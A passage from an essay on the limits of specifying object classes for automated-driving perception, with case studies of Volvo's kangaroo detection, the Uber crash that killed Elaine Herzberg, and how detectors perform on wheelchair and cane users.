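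Hoss and colleagues, using Czarnecki and Salay's terms, divide a perception specification into a concept specification, which covers what to perceive, and a performance specification, which covers how well to perceive it. They trace the doubt that a concept specification can be complete to a 2012 paper by Spanfelner and colleagues, who held that this may be impossible because a model of the environment cannot, in general, cover all the necessary relations and properties. Other engineers call this ontological uncertainty. The computer scientist Seshia makes the point more simply in a set of slides on hard-to-formalise tasks, by asking how one would specify "a car".

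In practice, developers use examples to fill the gaps in the specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) starts from the requirement that perception should detect all and only the things that affect control decisions, and treats the training data as an implicit specification of that requirement. Someone then has to validate that the data is correct and complete. Proving that a collection of recordings covers everything relevant is no easier than proving that a list of classes does.

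The review takes the term "open context" from Poddey, Brade and colleagues at Bosch (2019). *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* uses the term for public, unstructured surroundings with infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, which nobody can write down completely. These surroundings also change, and new features can appear after a company has released its system.

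Poddey and colleagues say that developing such a system involves a purpose, a context and a realisation, meaning what the engineers build. Engineers can't describe any of the three completely, and each depends on the others. For example, metal structures by the road matter for a car with radar, but heat radiation usually doesn't matter unless the car has a sensor that responds to it. So engineers can't decide which features of a road are relevant until they know how the car senses it. The written purpose is also incomplete because the people who write it always mean more than they write, which is one reason a system can meet its specification and still be unsafe.

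Poddey and colleagues imagine an omniscient observer who could classify every combination of purpose, context and system as perfectly valid or not. If engineers had this observer's boundary, they could validate a system by checking it against that boundary. Poddey and colleagues argue that nobody could determine the boundary, or manage its complexity if they did, so they aim for a system without unreasonable risk rather than a perfect one.

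The infinitely many characteristics that Poddey and colleagues describe are close to Waismann's remark that no description of a material object is ever complete, while the new features that appear after release tend to produce missing classes. Neither is quite open texture, because the omniscient observer would know everything about the food cart and still have no answer about whether it is a vehicle. But Poddey and colleagues ask the observer to judge whether the system is valid, and the observer could often do that without deciding what to call the cart, since the car mainly has to avoid hitting the cart or the man behind it. The best reason for optimism in the engineering literature is that classes are a means of choosing safe behaviour, so a specification might not have to settle every question about them. Engineers already work partly this way. One told the interviewers that precise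 specifications for every function of an automated driving system are hard to write, and that his field instead has high-level measures such as safety and traffic comfort.

### Using people as the standard

If nobody can define a car, a requirement could refer to people's ability to recognise one. Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues do this on the principle that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's judgement, it shouldn't affect the machine's output.

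To apply the principle, they had to measure how much change people tolerate. They chose eight kinds of alteration that could cause hazards, including frost, blur, brightness and noise, and scored the visible change in each picture from 0 (invisible or an improvement) to 1. About 2,000 people then saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a patch of visual noise, and chose "car" or "not car". The main experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each alteration. Five people judged each picture, giving 80,000 judgements.

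The threshold is the amount of change at which people's performance falls significantly. For frost, people's accuracy held up to a change of 0.84, and they kept giving the same answers up to 0.91. Each threshold gives a requirement that a computer can check. Up to 0.84, a classifier must be at least as accurate on frosted pictures as on the originals, and up to 0.91, its labels must stay as consistent as they do under tiny changes.

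Hu and colleagues tested 13 existing image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The shortfalls were often small. On the larger of the two image datasets, the six classifiers tested on frost missed the required accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. The researchers weren't surprised, since nobody had trained the classifiers on the full range of changes that people tolerate. They think better training might close the gap.

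This is an advance because it replaces an arbitrary pass mark with a reasoned one, but it mostly addresses how well a system must perceive. Hoss and colleagues class an earlier version of the approach as a performance specification. The experiment supports that classification, since the correct answers for "car" came from the existing class hierarchy of a picture collection, where people had already decided what counted as a car.

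The method does little to fix the failures of a class list. Participants had to choose "car" or "not car", so if they had been shown a golf cart, the majority's choice would have looked like a fact about golf carts. The requirement to keep the same label doesn't depend on the label being correct, so a classifier that always labelled wheelchair users as debris, with or without frost, would satisfy it. The human data is also specific to one task, one kind of picture and one set of alterations, so each new class needs a new experiment.

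The principle could apply to behaviour instead, by requiring the car to do what a careful driver would do. This comes closer to what a specification needs, because people can slow down for an object they can't name. But the standard is harder to state. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023) point out in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* that the "reasonable care" the law expects of drivers is ambiguous and depends on social norms that may change. And researchers can record drivers' responses only to scenes that someone has thought to show them, so this approach also depends on a list, in this case of test scenes.

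### Specifying part of a concept

A partial specification avoids most of these difficulties because it isn't meant to be complete. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, define a complete specification as one that allows exactly one output for every legal input. A partial specification can leave some outputs open. They recommend writing the strongest partial specification possible and adding requirements for the training and test data.

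One form is a sufficient condition. If an object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, and is standing, it is very likely a pedestrian. Many pedestrians don't meet this condition, such as someone in a wheelchair or missing an arm, so failing it doesn't rule an object out. A necessary condition can only rule objects out. Salay and Czarnecki give the example that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall, so anything taller very likely isn't one.

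They also use invariants, which are changes that shouldn't affect the answer. A pedestrian is still a pedestrian if she appears further left in the picture or if it starts to snow. Context can supply rules too. A human shape in a shop window may be a mannequin, so one could rule that nothing in a shop window is a pedestrian.

Engineers can use these conditions to find gaps in the training data, guide training, verify the finished network, and check its output on the road, where a violation can trigger an intervention. Unlike a finite set of examples, a good condition applies to an unlimited number of cases, including ones nobody recorded.

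Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) use partial specifications to improve a dataset. They look for the attributes that most commonly accompany the concept "pedestrian" and add matching pictures to the training data. For instance, they find that a pedestrian may have a wheelchair, so they add pictures of pedestrians in wheelchairs. This is a sensible way to find missing examples that people already associate with the word, but it won't find things that nobody associates with pedestrians yet.

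Salay and Czarnecki call a deeper difficulty the grounding problem. Their sufficient condition for "pedestrian" refers to legs, arms, torsos and heads, and a programmer can't completely specify those in terms of pixels either. They suggest a description closer to the image, such as a jointed wire-frame figure, which a computer can compare with a picture, but that approach still learns part of its model from examples.

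The qualification "very likely" also matters in both conditions. A street performer on stilts may be three metres tall and is still a pedestrian, and the rule about shop windows doesn't cover a mannequin being carried across the road. These conditions describe typical cases, and a car that treated them as strict rules would make false assumptions about object classes. They are useful as checks that prompt the car to be careful, provided that the engineers allow for exceptions like the performer when they decide what the car does after a violation. Salay and Czarnecki's *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications* (2019) proposes and evaluates ways of building such conditions into development, but does not present them as a full definition.

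An engineer can also write a requirement in purely geometric terms, such as "detect obstacles within 10 metres". But when the car can't avoid hitting something, the object's class still matters, because hitting a person is far worse than hitting a bin.

### Only the objects in the ODD

A list of object classes may not need to cover everything, because a car only has to recognise what it will meet in its operational design domain (ODD). A robotaxi in Phoenix, for example, can do without a class for reindeer.

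This reply succeeds completely when every object in the ODD comes from a simulator's catalogue. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out a safety case for an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. The system's developers identified the pedestrians it would meet by going through the simulator's object catalogue, which had men and women in business or casual clothes, boys in jeans and a sweatshirt, and male road workers. Other traffic was outside the ODD, so they took some basic shapes from the catalogue as examples of non-pedestrians. The list has no girls, but the simulated road contains only what the catalogue supplies, so anyone can quickly check that the list covers every pedestrian on it.

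Real streets have no complete catalogue of objects. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) reports that most automated driving systems under consideration for deployment depend on a carefully drawn operational design domain to make specification manageable, but that specification remains difficult. One reason it gives is that the car cannot observe other road users' intentions, so engineers have to make assumptions about them. If an assumption is false, the safety of the whole system is in question.

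Sogokon and colleagues describe a proposal by Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia to state such assumptions openly in a contract, under which the system guarantees certain behaviour as long as its surroundings meet certain conditions. The coverage claim would be one of those conditions. This is clearly better than leaving it unstated, because testers could look for objects that violate it and the company could decide in advance what the car should do when it meets one. But writing the condition down doesn't make it true. An operator can keep its cars off motorways and out of the snow, but it can't control which objects end up on the road, such as cargo that falls off a lorry.

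## Why did kangaroos defeat a system that recognised moose?

Operators can't keep wild animals off the road either, and the kangaroo is the animal best known for troubling a driving system. In 2017 several news outlets reported that kangaroos were baffling Volvo's self-driving cars. Volvo was actually working on an automatic brake for cars with human drivers, but the fault was real. Software that coped with moose misjudged the distance to a hopping kangaroo.

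### What Volvo was testing

In late October 2015 a team of Volvo safety engineers went to Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve, near Canberra, to film kangaroos at the roadside. Volvo Cars announced the trip in a press release, which the trade magazine Autocar Professional reprinted on 30 October. The team wanted to develop a system that would detect kangaroos with radar and a camera, and brake if a collision was imminent. According to the release, there were over 20,000 kangaroo strikes a year on Australian roads, costing more than 75 million Australian dollars in insurance claims.

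The planned system was an extension of City Safety, a driver-assistance function whose owner documentation lists moose and horses as examples of large animals. A radar in the grille scans for moving objects, and a camera in the windscreen helps determine their direction. The system reacts 0.05 seconds after detecting an object, compared with about 1.2 seconds for a human driver. It first warns an inattentive driver, then brakes hard if necessary. Martin Magnusson, a senior safety engineer at Volvo, said the technology was "not designed to take responsibility away from drivers".

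Magnusson expected difficulties. Volvo's research in Sweden had dealt with moose, reindeer and cows, which are larger and slower than kangaroos and behave less erratically. Volvo had also designed its pedestrian detection mainly for city driving, whereas the kangaroo research was about highway speeds.

In June 2017 David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, told the Australian Broadcasting Corporation that a kangaroo in mid-flight "actually looks like it's further away", and then looks closer when it lands. According to the industry news site Just Auto, the software used the road surface as a reference point, which had worked in Sweden.

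Pickett also said that the kangaroo's changing outline was a problem. CGTN's *Kangaroos pose a unique problem to driverless cars in Australia* quotes him comparing kangaroos with people, whom Volvo's system identified by how they walk because they may be short, tall or wearing coats. He said that a kangaroo sitting by the road, one standing there and one in motion have different outlines. "All these shapes are actually different", he said, a remark also quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* (2017).

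Volvo's own release describes driver assistance, but headlines such as The Drive's *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos* and the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* attributed the problem to self-driving cars. Just Auto wrote of "autonomous drive prototypes". *Kangaroos steer self-driving cars astray* (Matthews, 2017) has an equally misleading headline, but notes that Large Animal Detection was a feature of Volvo's 2017 S90 and XC90 models for detecting deer, elk and caribou.

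The press had some excuse for linking kangaroos to self-driving cars, although no finished self-driving car had failed to cope with them. Kevin McCann, managing director of Volvo Australia, told the *Guardian* that "a driverless car does not yet exist" and that technology to recognise kangaroos was part of developing one (SiliconANGLE, 2017). He expected Volvo to solve the problem by 2020.

### How a hop can add 25 metres

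Volvo published no algorithm, so what follows only illustrates how using the ground as a reference can produce the error Pickett described.

A single camera records the direction of each point in the scene but not its distance. If the road is flat and the object is standing on it, geometry can supply the distance. Suppose the camera is at height *h* above the road and an animal is standing *d* metres ahead. The line from the camera to the animal's feet slopes down at an angle θ below the horizontal, and

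tan θ = *h* / *d*.

The software can work out θ from how far below the horizon the feet appear in the picture. It then uses the known value of *h* to calculate the distance, *d* = *h* / tan θ. The nearer the feet are to the horizon, the further away the animal must be.

Now suppose the animal jumps and its feet are at height *z* above the road. They are only *h* − *z* below the camera, so the angle is smaller:

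tan θ = (*h* − *z*) / *d*.

The software still assumes that the feet are on the road and puts this smaller angle into its old formula. The distance it calculates is

*h* / tan θ = *d* · *h* / (*h* − *z*).

For a camera 1.3 metres above the ground and a kangaroo with its feet half a metre up, *h* / (*h* − *z*) is 1.3 / 0.8, or 1.625. The formula therefore gives a distance of 65 metres for a kangaroo 40 metres away, then 40 again when it lands. The percentage error is the same at any distance, but it grows quickly with the height of the jump. With the feet a metre up, the formula would give 173 metres instead of 40. If the feet were level with the camera, they would appear on the horizon and the formula would give no distance.

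An error of 25 metres could easily delay braking. At 100 kilometres an hour a car covers 27.8 metres a second, so it would reach an animal 40 metres ahead in 1.4 seconds and one 65 metres ahead in 2.3 seconds. A system set to brake when a collision is less than two seconds away would brake for the standing kangaroo but not yet for the one in mid-air.

The distance reading also changes implausibly fast. A half-metre fall takes about a third of a second, so even to a parked car the kangaroo would seem to come 25 metres closer in that time, a speed of about 280 kilometres an hour. Tracking software that discards impossible movements as noise might therefore discard the kangaroo.

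Volvo's system also had radar, which measures distance by how long a radio signal takes to return, without using the ground as a reference. Neither Volvo's release nor the press reports explain why the radar didn't correct the camera. The system may have braked only when both sensors agreed, a common way to avoid unnecessary braking. If so, a camera estimate 25 metres beyond the radar's could have prevented braking.

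### Is a kangaroo an animal?

The main fault was the false assumption that all large animals keep their feet on or near the road. The formula depends on this, so it works for a walking moose but not for a hopping kangaroo. Waismann's open texture was not involved, because everyone agrees that a kangaroo is an animal. Whether a small wallaby counts as a *large* animal is a matter of ordinary vagueness, which Volvo could settle by choosing a weight.

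The failure could arguably be called a missing class instead. Volvo's engineers had developed the class, whatever its name, with moose, reindeer and cows in mind, and Pickett's remark about outlines suggests that the software didn't reliably recognise kangaroos. On this view, the class meant something like "animals shaped like a moose", which excludes kangaroos.

That describes the outline problem reasonably well, but not the distance problem. If Volvo had added a "kangaroo" class and collected enough pictures to recognise one in any posture, the software would have labelled the animal correctly but still placed it 65 metres away. To correct the distance, engineers would have had to stop using the ground as a reference, at least for that class. Volvo already had deer in mind, and the same formula would also misplace a leaping deer, though presumably this happened too rarely in Sweden to attract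 attention.

The outline problem can also look like a sensing failure. Many detectors find and label objects in a single step and report only those that score well enough for some class. If a crouching kangaroo scores badly for every class, the detector draws no box around it, even if the camera recorded it clearly. An engineer looking only at the output couldn't tell whether this had happened or the image was too dark to show the kangaroo.

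### Research, crash tests and Tesla

Saleh and colleagues, in *Effective Vehicle Based Kangaroo Detection for Collision Warning Systems*, had too little labelled data to train a neural network to detect kangaroos, so they used a photorealistic simulator to generate depth images of highway scenes with kangaroos in them. They trained Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, on these images, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a colour.

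Depth images avoid the ground problem because they record the distance to the animal. But simulated kangaroos move only as programmed, so a detector could do well in simulation and still fail on an unexpected posture. *Computer Vision for a Camel-Vehicle Collision Mitigation System* (2023) cites kangaroo research that relied on simulated images because nobody had annotated enough real ones.

Car safety ratings give manufacturers little reason to fill the gap. ANCAP, the independent body that gives Australian cars their star ratings, tests automatic braking and similar features against five kinds of target: a car, a motorcyclist, a cyclist, an adult pedestrian and a child pedestrian. *ANCAP's Testing of Active Safety Features* (Deylen, 2024), a presentation by an ANCAP engineer to a symposium on wildlife collisions, lists no animal targets.

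Test targets are hard to make. ANCAP's pedestrian dummies copy the posture and proportions of an average adult or a seven-year-old, and their gait comes from video analysis of people walking. Their surfaces have to reflect infrared light as skin, hair and clothes do, and their radar reflections must match measured values at rest and in motion. A kangaroo dummy built to the same standard would have to hop, and making it would require similar measurements of live kangaroos.

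In 2024, four years after McCann's date for a solution, Deylen gave several reasons why common safety systems found marsupials "incredibly hard to detect and reliably react to". They vary in shape and size, which makes them hard to classify. They are hard to see because they are mostly nocturnal and their colouring blends into the background. They are also fast and agile, so a car that has seen and classified one may still not predict where it will go. Deylen stressed that detecting them is not impossible.

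Australian regulators have also concentrated on cars and people. In its draft *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), the Department of Infrastructure says automatic emergency braking is meant to avoid or soften rear-end collisions with passenger cars and impacts with pedestrians.

Australia has enough animal collisions to justify a test. CollisionWeek's *Australia's AAMI Reports More Than 24,000 Animal Collision Claims in 2025* (2026) reports that the insurer's wildlife claims averaged over 9,000 Australian dollars and that the crashes wrote off more than 4,500 vehicles. NRMA Insurance received another 15,000 animal claims that year, up 21% on 2024, and techAU's *60% of Australian drivers are actively turning off driver-assist safety features* reports that 84% of them involved kangaroos. SiliconANGLE misstated a similar figure in 2017, when it wrote that almost 90% of road accidents in Australia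 involve kangaroos. The figure it went on to cite was nine in ten of about 19,000 collisions with animals.

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), has been available in Australia since September 2025, so it must have encountered many kangaroos. According to Information Age, a magazine for computing professionals, Tesla told a parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that its cars had driven more than 160 million kilometres in Australia and New Zealand with the system on. Tesla Mag's *160 millions de km en FSD*, on a French site for Tesla enthusiasts, adds that the company claims 40% fewer collisions with the system on than with it off, though Tesla doesn't explain how it counted them. None of these figures separates collisions with animals from other collisions. Drivers may also be more likely to use the system on easy roads than on a country road at dusk, which would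 lower its collision rate whether or not it can detect kangaroos.

An independent test in Queensland adds little about animals. In *100 days behind the wheel of a self-driving car*, Zheng (2026) reports that he and his colleagues used a Tesla Model Y with the system every day for more than 100 days. They recorded over 500 events in which the driver had to intervene or the system showed an important limitation, and they never completed a trip without intervening. The recurring problems he describes include school-zone speed limits, railway crossings, merging and roundabouts, but not animals, perhaps because one car on everyday trips met very few. Zheng has since set up White Box Autonomy, a public archive of such events that other drivers can add to. Enough reports from rural drivers might eventually show how the system handles kangaroos.

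### Deer and kittens in the dark

Many collisions with animals happen because the camera never gets a usable picture, regardless of the system's classes or assumptions. Deer are the most harmful example. In *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing*, Puppala (2025) puts the annual toll in the United States at nearly 2.1 million collisions, about 440 deaths and 59,000 injuries.

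Puppala's warning system uses a thermal camera, which records the heat an animal gives off and so doesn't need headlights or contrasting colours. In field tests it detected deer with 88 to 92% accuracy in difficult conditions where ordinary cameras managed less than 60%. When its confidence that a deer is ahead is high enough, the car also alerts nearby vehicles by radio. The whole process takes less than a tenth of a second, in which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels under three metres. The system's range is limited because a distant deer covers too few pixels. Puppala, who treats the system as a proof of concept, says this is its main limitation, and it is a serious one on a fast road.

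A thermal camera would have helped Volvo's system detect kangaroos at night. But if the camera's software estimated distance with the same formula, it would still have misjudged how far away a hopping kangaroo was.

Other projects put the sensors beside the road. On a 300-metre stretch of the Monaro Highway near Michelago, south of Canberra, heat-sensing and optical cameras monitor the verges while software looks for kangaroos, deer and wombats. Vázquez (2026), in *Animal Warning System That May Save Lives Begins Trial on Australian Highway*, explains that a roadside sign lights up when the system detects an animal. A Queensland project, *The Development and Performance Testing of a Large Animal Activated Roadside Monitoring and Alert System*, aimed to detect cassowaries, large flightless birds, at 200 to 300 metres. A fixed camera always views the same background, so anything new stands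 out, but it protects only the road in front of it.

Fences can prevent collisions without a car having to detect the animal. Fraser Shilling, who runs a California programme that tracks roadkill, told *Smithsonian* magazine that fencing along major roads, combined with overpasses or tunnels for wildlife, could nearly eliminate these collisions in some places. The World Economic Forum article quotes his complaint that work on smart vehicles "kind of avoids the question" of why nobody builds these fences and crossings. He is probably right about known hotspots, but fencing every road in rural Australia is unrealistic.

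Pets can be a problem for automated cars simply because they are hard to see. In early October 2026 Tesla extended the hours of its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, from 10 pm to 11 pm. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that the main problem the company was working on was how to avoid running over pets that don't show up well after dark. His example was "grey kittens on grey tarmac", in a post Potter quotes at length in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*. The service ran until midnight when it opened in June 2025, as Popa (2026) points out in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*. Musk gave no figures on how often the cars miss an animal, so Popa's headline goes a little further than he did.

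A kitten is clearly an animal, and the software doesn't have to know that it's a kitten. Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night* explains that the car must first notice that something is on the road. Tesla's cars use only cameras, which need light and contrast. Lidar supplies its own light and measures shape, so the colour of the tarmac matters much less, although a kitten is so small that it returns few laser points at a distance.

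Musk wrote that ordinary cameras can see very well in the dark if the AI analyses photon counts, the raw amount of light reaching the sensor, according to *The Surprising Challenge of Musk's Autonomous Taxi* in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. He has a point, because ordinary image processing discards faint differences in brightness that a neural network could use. But if the kitten and the road send the camera almost the same amount of light, there is little difference to recover.

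More sensors don't solve every case either. Waymo's robotaxis use lidar and radar as well as cameras, but one killed a cat in San Francisco in 2025, and another struck a dog there late that year. According to Globes, Waymo said the cat had run under the car as it was moving off. If so, its colour and class label were probably irrelevant. Once an animal is underneath a car, outward-facing sensors may no longer detect it, and the car is safe to move only if its software keeps a record that something went under and hasn't come out.

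Human drivers often can't say what they hit either. *Wildlife Witnesses* (2026), a press release from the Australian insurer Youi, reports that 30% of people who had made a claim named at least two animals they might have hit. This hardly matters for braking, because a driver can brake for a shape without identifying it. It matters more for swerving, which road-safety experts count among the most dangerous reactions to an animal, though 18% of the drivers Youi surveyed said they would do it. A driver might reasonably take a risk to avoid a person but would be foolish to take the same risk for a wallaby, so a car that can't tell the two apart has no good rule for when to swerve.

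## When does a system fail to recognise a person as a person?

A wrong label contributed to the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, the first known pedestrian death involving an automated test car. As she pushed a bicycle across the road, a test car from Uber's self-driving division detected her 5.6 seconds before reaching her. It labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never a pedestrian, and hit her at 63 kilometres an hour. A wrong label needn't be fatal, because a car can brake for a shape it can't identify.

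The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the seconds before the collision from the car's own recordings. The board investigates transport accidents in the United States and does not assign legal blame.

### Herzberg's changing labels

The crash happened just before 10 pm on a dry road with street lighting. The car was in the right-hand lane at about 72 kilometres an hour, and Herzberg was crossing from its left at a point with no pedestrian crossing. Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The table shows how the software classified her.

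| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | travels along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | stays still after each switch, otherwise travels along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | travels along the left lane |
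| 1.5 | other | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | moves into the car's path |

The software forecast an object's path from its label and its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. The label supplied a likely goal. For example, the software generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

When an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It then had only one position, which is not enough to calculate a speed, so it usually predicted that the object would stay still. If the label then stayed the same for another reading or two, the software had a short history of positions and predicted that the object would follow its lane. The software never assigned a goal to an object labelled "other", and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

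Herzberg was walking across the lanes, which matched neither of the software's predictions. At an average walking pace, she would have covered about seven metres in 5.6 seconds, roughly the width of two lanes. The car's measurements showed this movement, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her. Forecasting benchmarks such as Argoverse 2 can hide this kind of fault because they give the forecasting model a ready-made class and track.

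Even if the software had labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could forecast a crossing path from a pedestrian's speed if it kept detecting her and labelling her as a pedestrian. The NTSB says the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design took no account of jaywalkers. Uber knew that people jaywalk, and its operator training included motorised dummies that crossed the road away from crosswalks. Several operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

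### Why the car didn't brake

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop. Uber limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the braking took 1.4 seconds to reach that limit because it could increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. A car travelling at 20 metres per second therefore needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact would have been just in time.

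The system then took no action for one second. Uber had programmed this delay, which it called action suppression, to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it gave her no alert. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. At 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

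The operator had been looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the crash and took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. In autumn 2017 the company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it seldom checked the videos that would have shown whether operators were watching the road. It had also switched off Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking. The other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, which the NTSB thought drugs might have influenced.

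The crash is the best-documented example of how a wrong label can mislead a driving system, because investigators had the label, the forecast and the car's response for each moment. It doesn't show that a wrong label alone is enough to kill someone, since any of several safeguards might have prevented the crash.

Uber fixed the specific faults by changing its software to keep an object's history when the label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without the one-second delay, even if braking could only soften a collision. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, and didn't hit her. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a scene its engineers already knew in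 detail.

### A wheelchair moving backwards

Jutta Treviranus, who directs a research centre for inclusive design in Toronto, has a friend who moves her wheelchair backwards by pushing with her feet. Treviranus ran recordings of her through models developed for automated vehicles. Moura (2022) gives a second-hand account in *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, written for an American disability-rights organisation. In it, the system didn't recognise the woman as a person and indicated that the car should drive on through the junction, where it would have hit her.

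In her own 2018 account, Treviranus adds that the developers told her the models needed more data about people in wheelchairs. When she tested the models after this extra training, they still chose to run her friend over, and with greater confidence. She supposed that they had learned from typical wheelchairs to expect her friend to move the other way.

This is a personal report. It doesn't identify the systems or give any measurements that someone else could check, and Moura calls it anecdotal. But it is easy to see how the extra data could have had this effect. Suppose every wheelchair in the training data has moved in the direction its user is facing. A simple rule from the mathematician Laplace says that after *n* such wheelchairs, the probability that the next will do the same is

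(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

If a forecasting model has seen ten wheelchairs and all of them moved the way they faced, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 92% probability that the next one will too. After a thousand such wheelchairs, the probability is 99.9%. The added data improves the forecast for most wheelchair users, but makes the model more confident in its wrong forecast for Treviranus's friend, who pushes herself backwards. Recordings of people who move this way would help, but someone has to know to include them. A good tracker might also detect her actual direction of travel, but the forecast could still be wrong if the model gave more weight to the direction she faced.

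### Wheelchairs and canes in tests

In *X-World*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) addressed the shortage of recordings by adding people with wheelchairs and walking canes to CARLA, a driving simulator widely used in research. They designed 28 models of mobility aids and adjusted their users' movements, including the way blind people sweep or tap a cane. Their 72,000 simulated images contain 224,951 pedestrians, of whom 18,803 use wheelchairs and 25,575 use canes. They also labelled 383 real images, mostly from YouTube videos, containing 264 wheelchair users and 209 cane users.

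They used these images to test Mask R-CNN, a standard network that finds objects and traces their outlines. The table gives its average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that depends on how many of the examples it finds, how few false alarms it raises and how accurately it traces outlines. A score of 30 therefore doesn't mean the network missed 70% of people. In every row, the researchers started with a network already trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

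| Tested on | Extra training | Other pedestrians | Wheelchair users | Cane users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated images | none | 30.2 | 8.9 | 36.0 |
| Simulated images | simulated | 62.8 | 31.3 | 47.4 |
| Real images | none | 48.8 | 22.5 | 69.0 |
| Real images | simulated | 9.2 | 5.1 | 19.9 |
| Real images | real | 39.0 | 28.2 | 57.6 |
| Real images | simulated and real | 38.5 | 30.3 | 55.7 |

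Wheelchair users had the lowest scores in every row. Cane users did better than other pedestrians on real images, probably because those images tend to show them alone and in the middle. For the canes themselves, the network scored less than 1 on simulated images, despite having thousands of examples to learn from. It also confused wheelchairs with bicycles and other two-wheelers. On the road, a system that mistakes a wheelchair for a bicycle may predict that it will move like one.

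Moura argues that software fails to recognise certain people because of its designers' decisions, not because these people are harder to identify. Decisions clearly matter, since someone chose which images to collect, and training with the simulated images more than tripled the score for wheelchair users in the simulator. But Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that some of the difficulty is real. A wheelchair hides part of the body, and a cane is only a few pixels wide. In one comparison, the score for wheelchair users fell from 38 to 26 when the test included mobility aids that the network hadn't seen in training.

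Moura makes a stronger argument that simulated data should not replace better data about disabled people. The network whose extra training used only simulated images scored just 5.1 for wheelchair users on real images. Adding simulated images to real ones raised the score only slightly, from 28.2 to 30.3. Collecting more real images carries risks too, since Moura points out that disabled people are already subject to excessive surveillance and that data about their disabilities can expose them to discrimination.

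Training the network on new types of people may also have made it worse at recognising the familiar ones. Its score for other pedestrians in real images fell from 48.8 to 39.0 after the extra training on real images. Part of that drop may have occurred because the retrained network had the harder task of telling the types apart.

Zhang and colleagues tested one older camera-based network, with no lidar or video, and a car that spots someone half a second late may still have time to stop. Their scores therefore can't show how often a modern robotaxi would miss a wheelchair user. Ohn-Bar, who also worked on X-World, reported in *Towards Robust and Perceptual Inclusive Mobile Robots* (2023) that leading perception models still failed on people with mobility aids. The best score for canes in his team's open competition was about 8%, up from less than 1% but still very low.

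Much of the related research concerns different problems. Zhang and colleagues mention detectors for wheelchairs and other aids that were trained in a single hospital, where the background hardly changes. Other projects use computer vision to help disabled people find their way. *Identifying Crucial Objects in Blind and Low-Vision Individuals’ Navigation*, for example, lists 90 objects that matter to blind walkers and reports that standard detection and segmentation models typically recognised only 12 to 15 of them. This is useful for designing apps for blind people, but it doesn't show whether a car would recognise a blind person.

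Zhang and colleagues also exaggerate when they say that disabled people were "entirely absent" from large datasets. nuScenes already included some wheelchair users, and Argoverse 2 later added more. Ohn-Bar, Gurari and colleagues say more cautiously, in a 2023 workshop announcement in *AVA*, that people with mobility aids were "mostly absent" from large pedestrian datasets.

Human drivers don't set a high standard for avoiding wheelchair users. Boess, Hiemstra-van Mastrigt and colleagues (2026), in *Wheelchair pedestrians assert participation and normality but compensate more for mobility barriers*, cite a 2015 estimate that pedestrians in wheelchairs in the United States had a death rate 36% higher than other pedestrians, and put the number of wheelchair users worldwide at about 80 million. An automated car could recognise wheelchair users less reliably than other pedestrians and still hit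 fewer of them than human drivers do.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, has warned that driving systems may not have been trained on the full variety of wheelchairs and mobility scooters, according to the British charity Disability Rights UK. The Commission added that people may not accept a fall in overall risk if one group, such as car occupants, benefits while another faces extra danger. A low average crash rate can't settle whether a system is acceptable, because wheelchair users are too small a share of pedestrians to affect the average much.

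### Costumes and a duck

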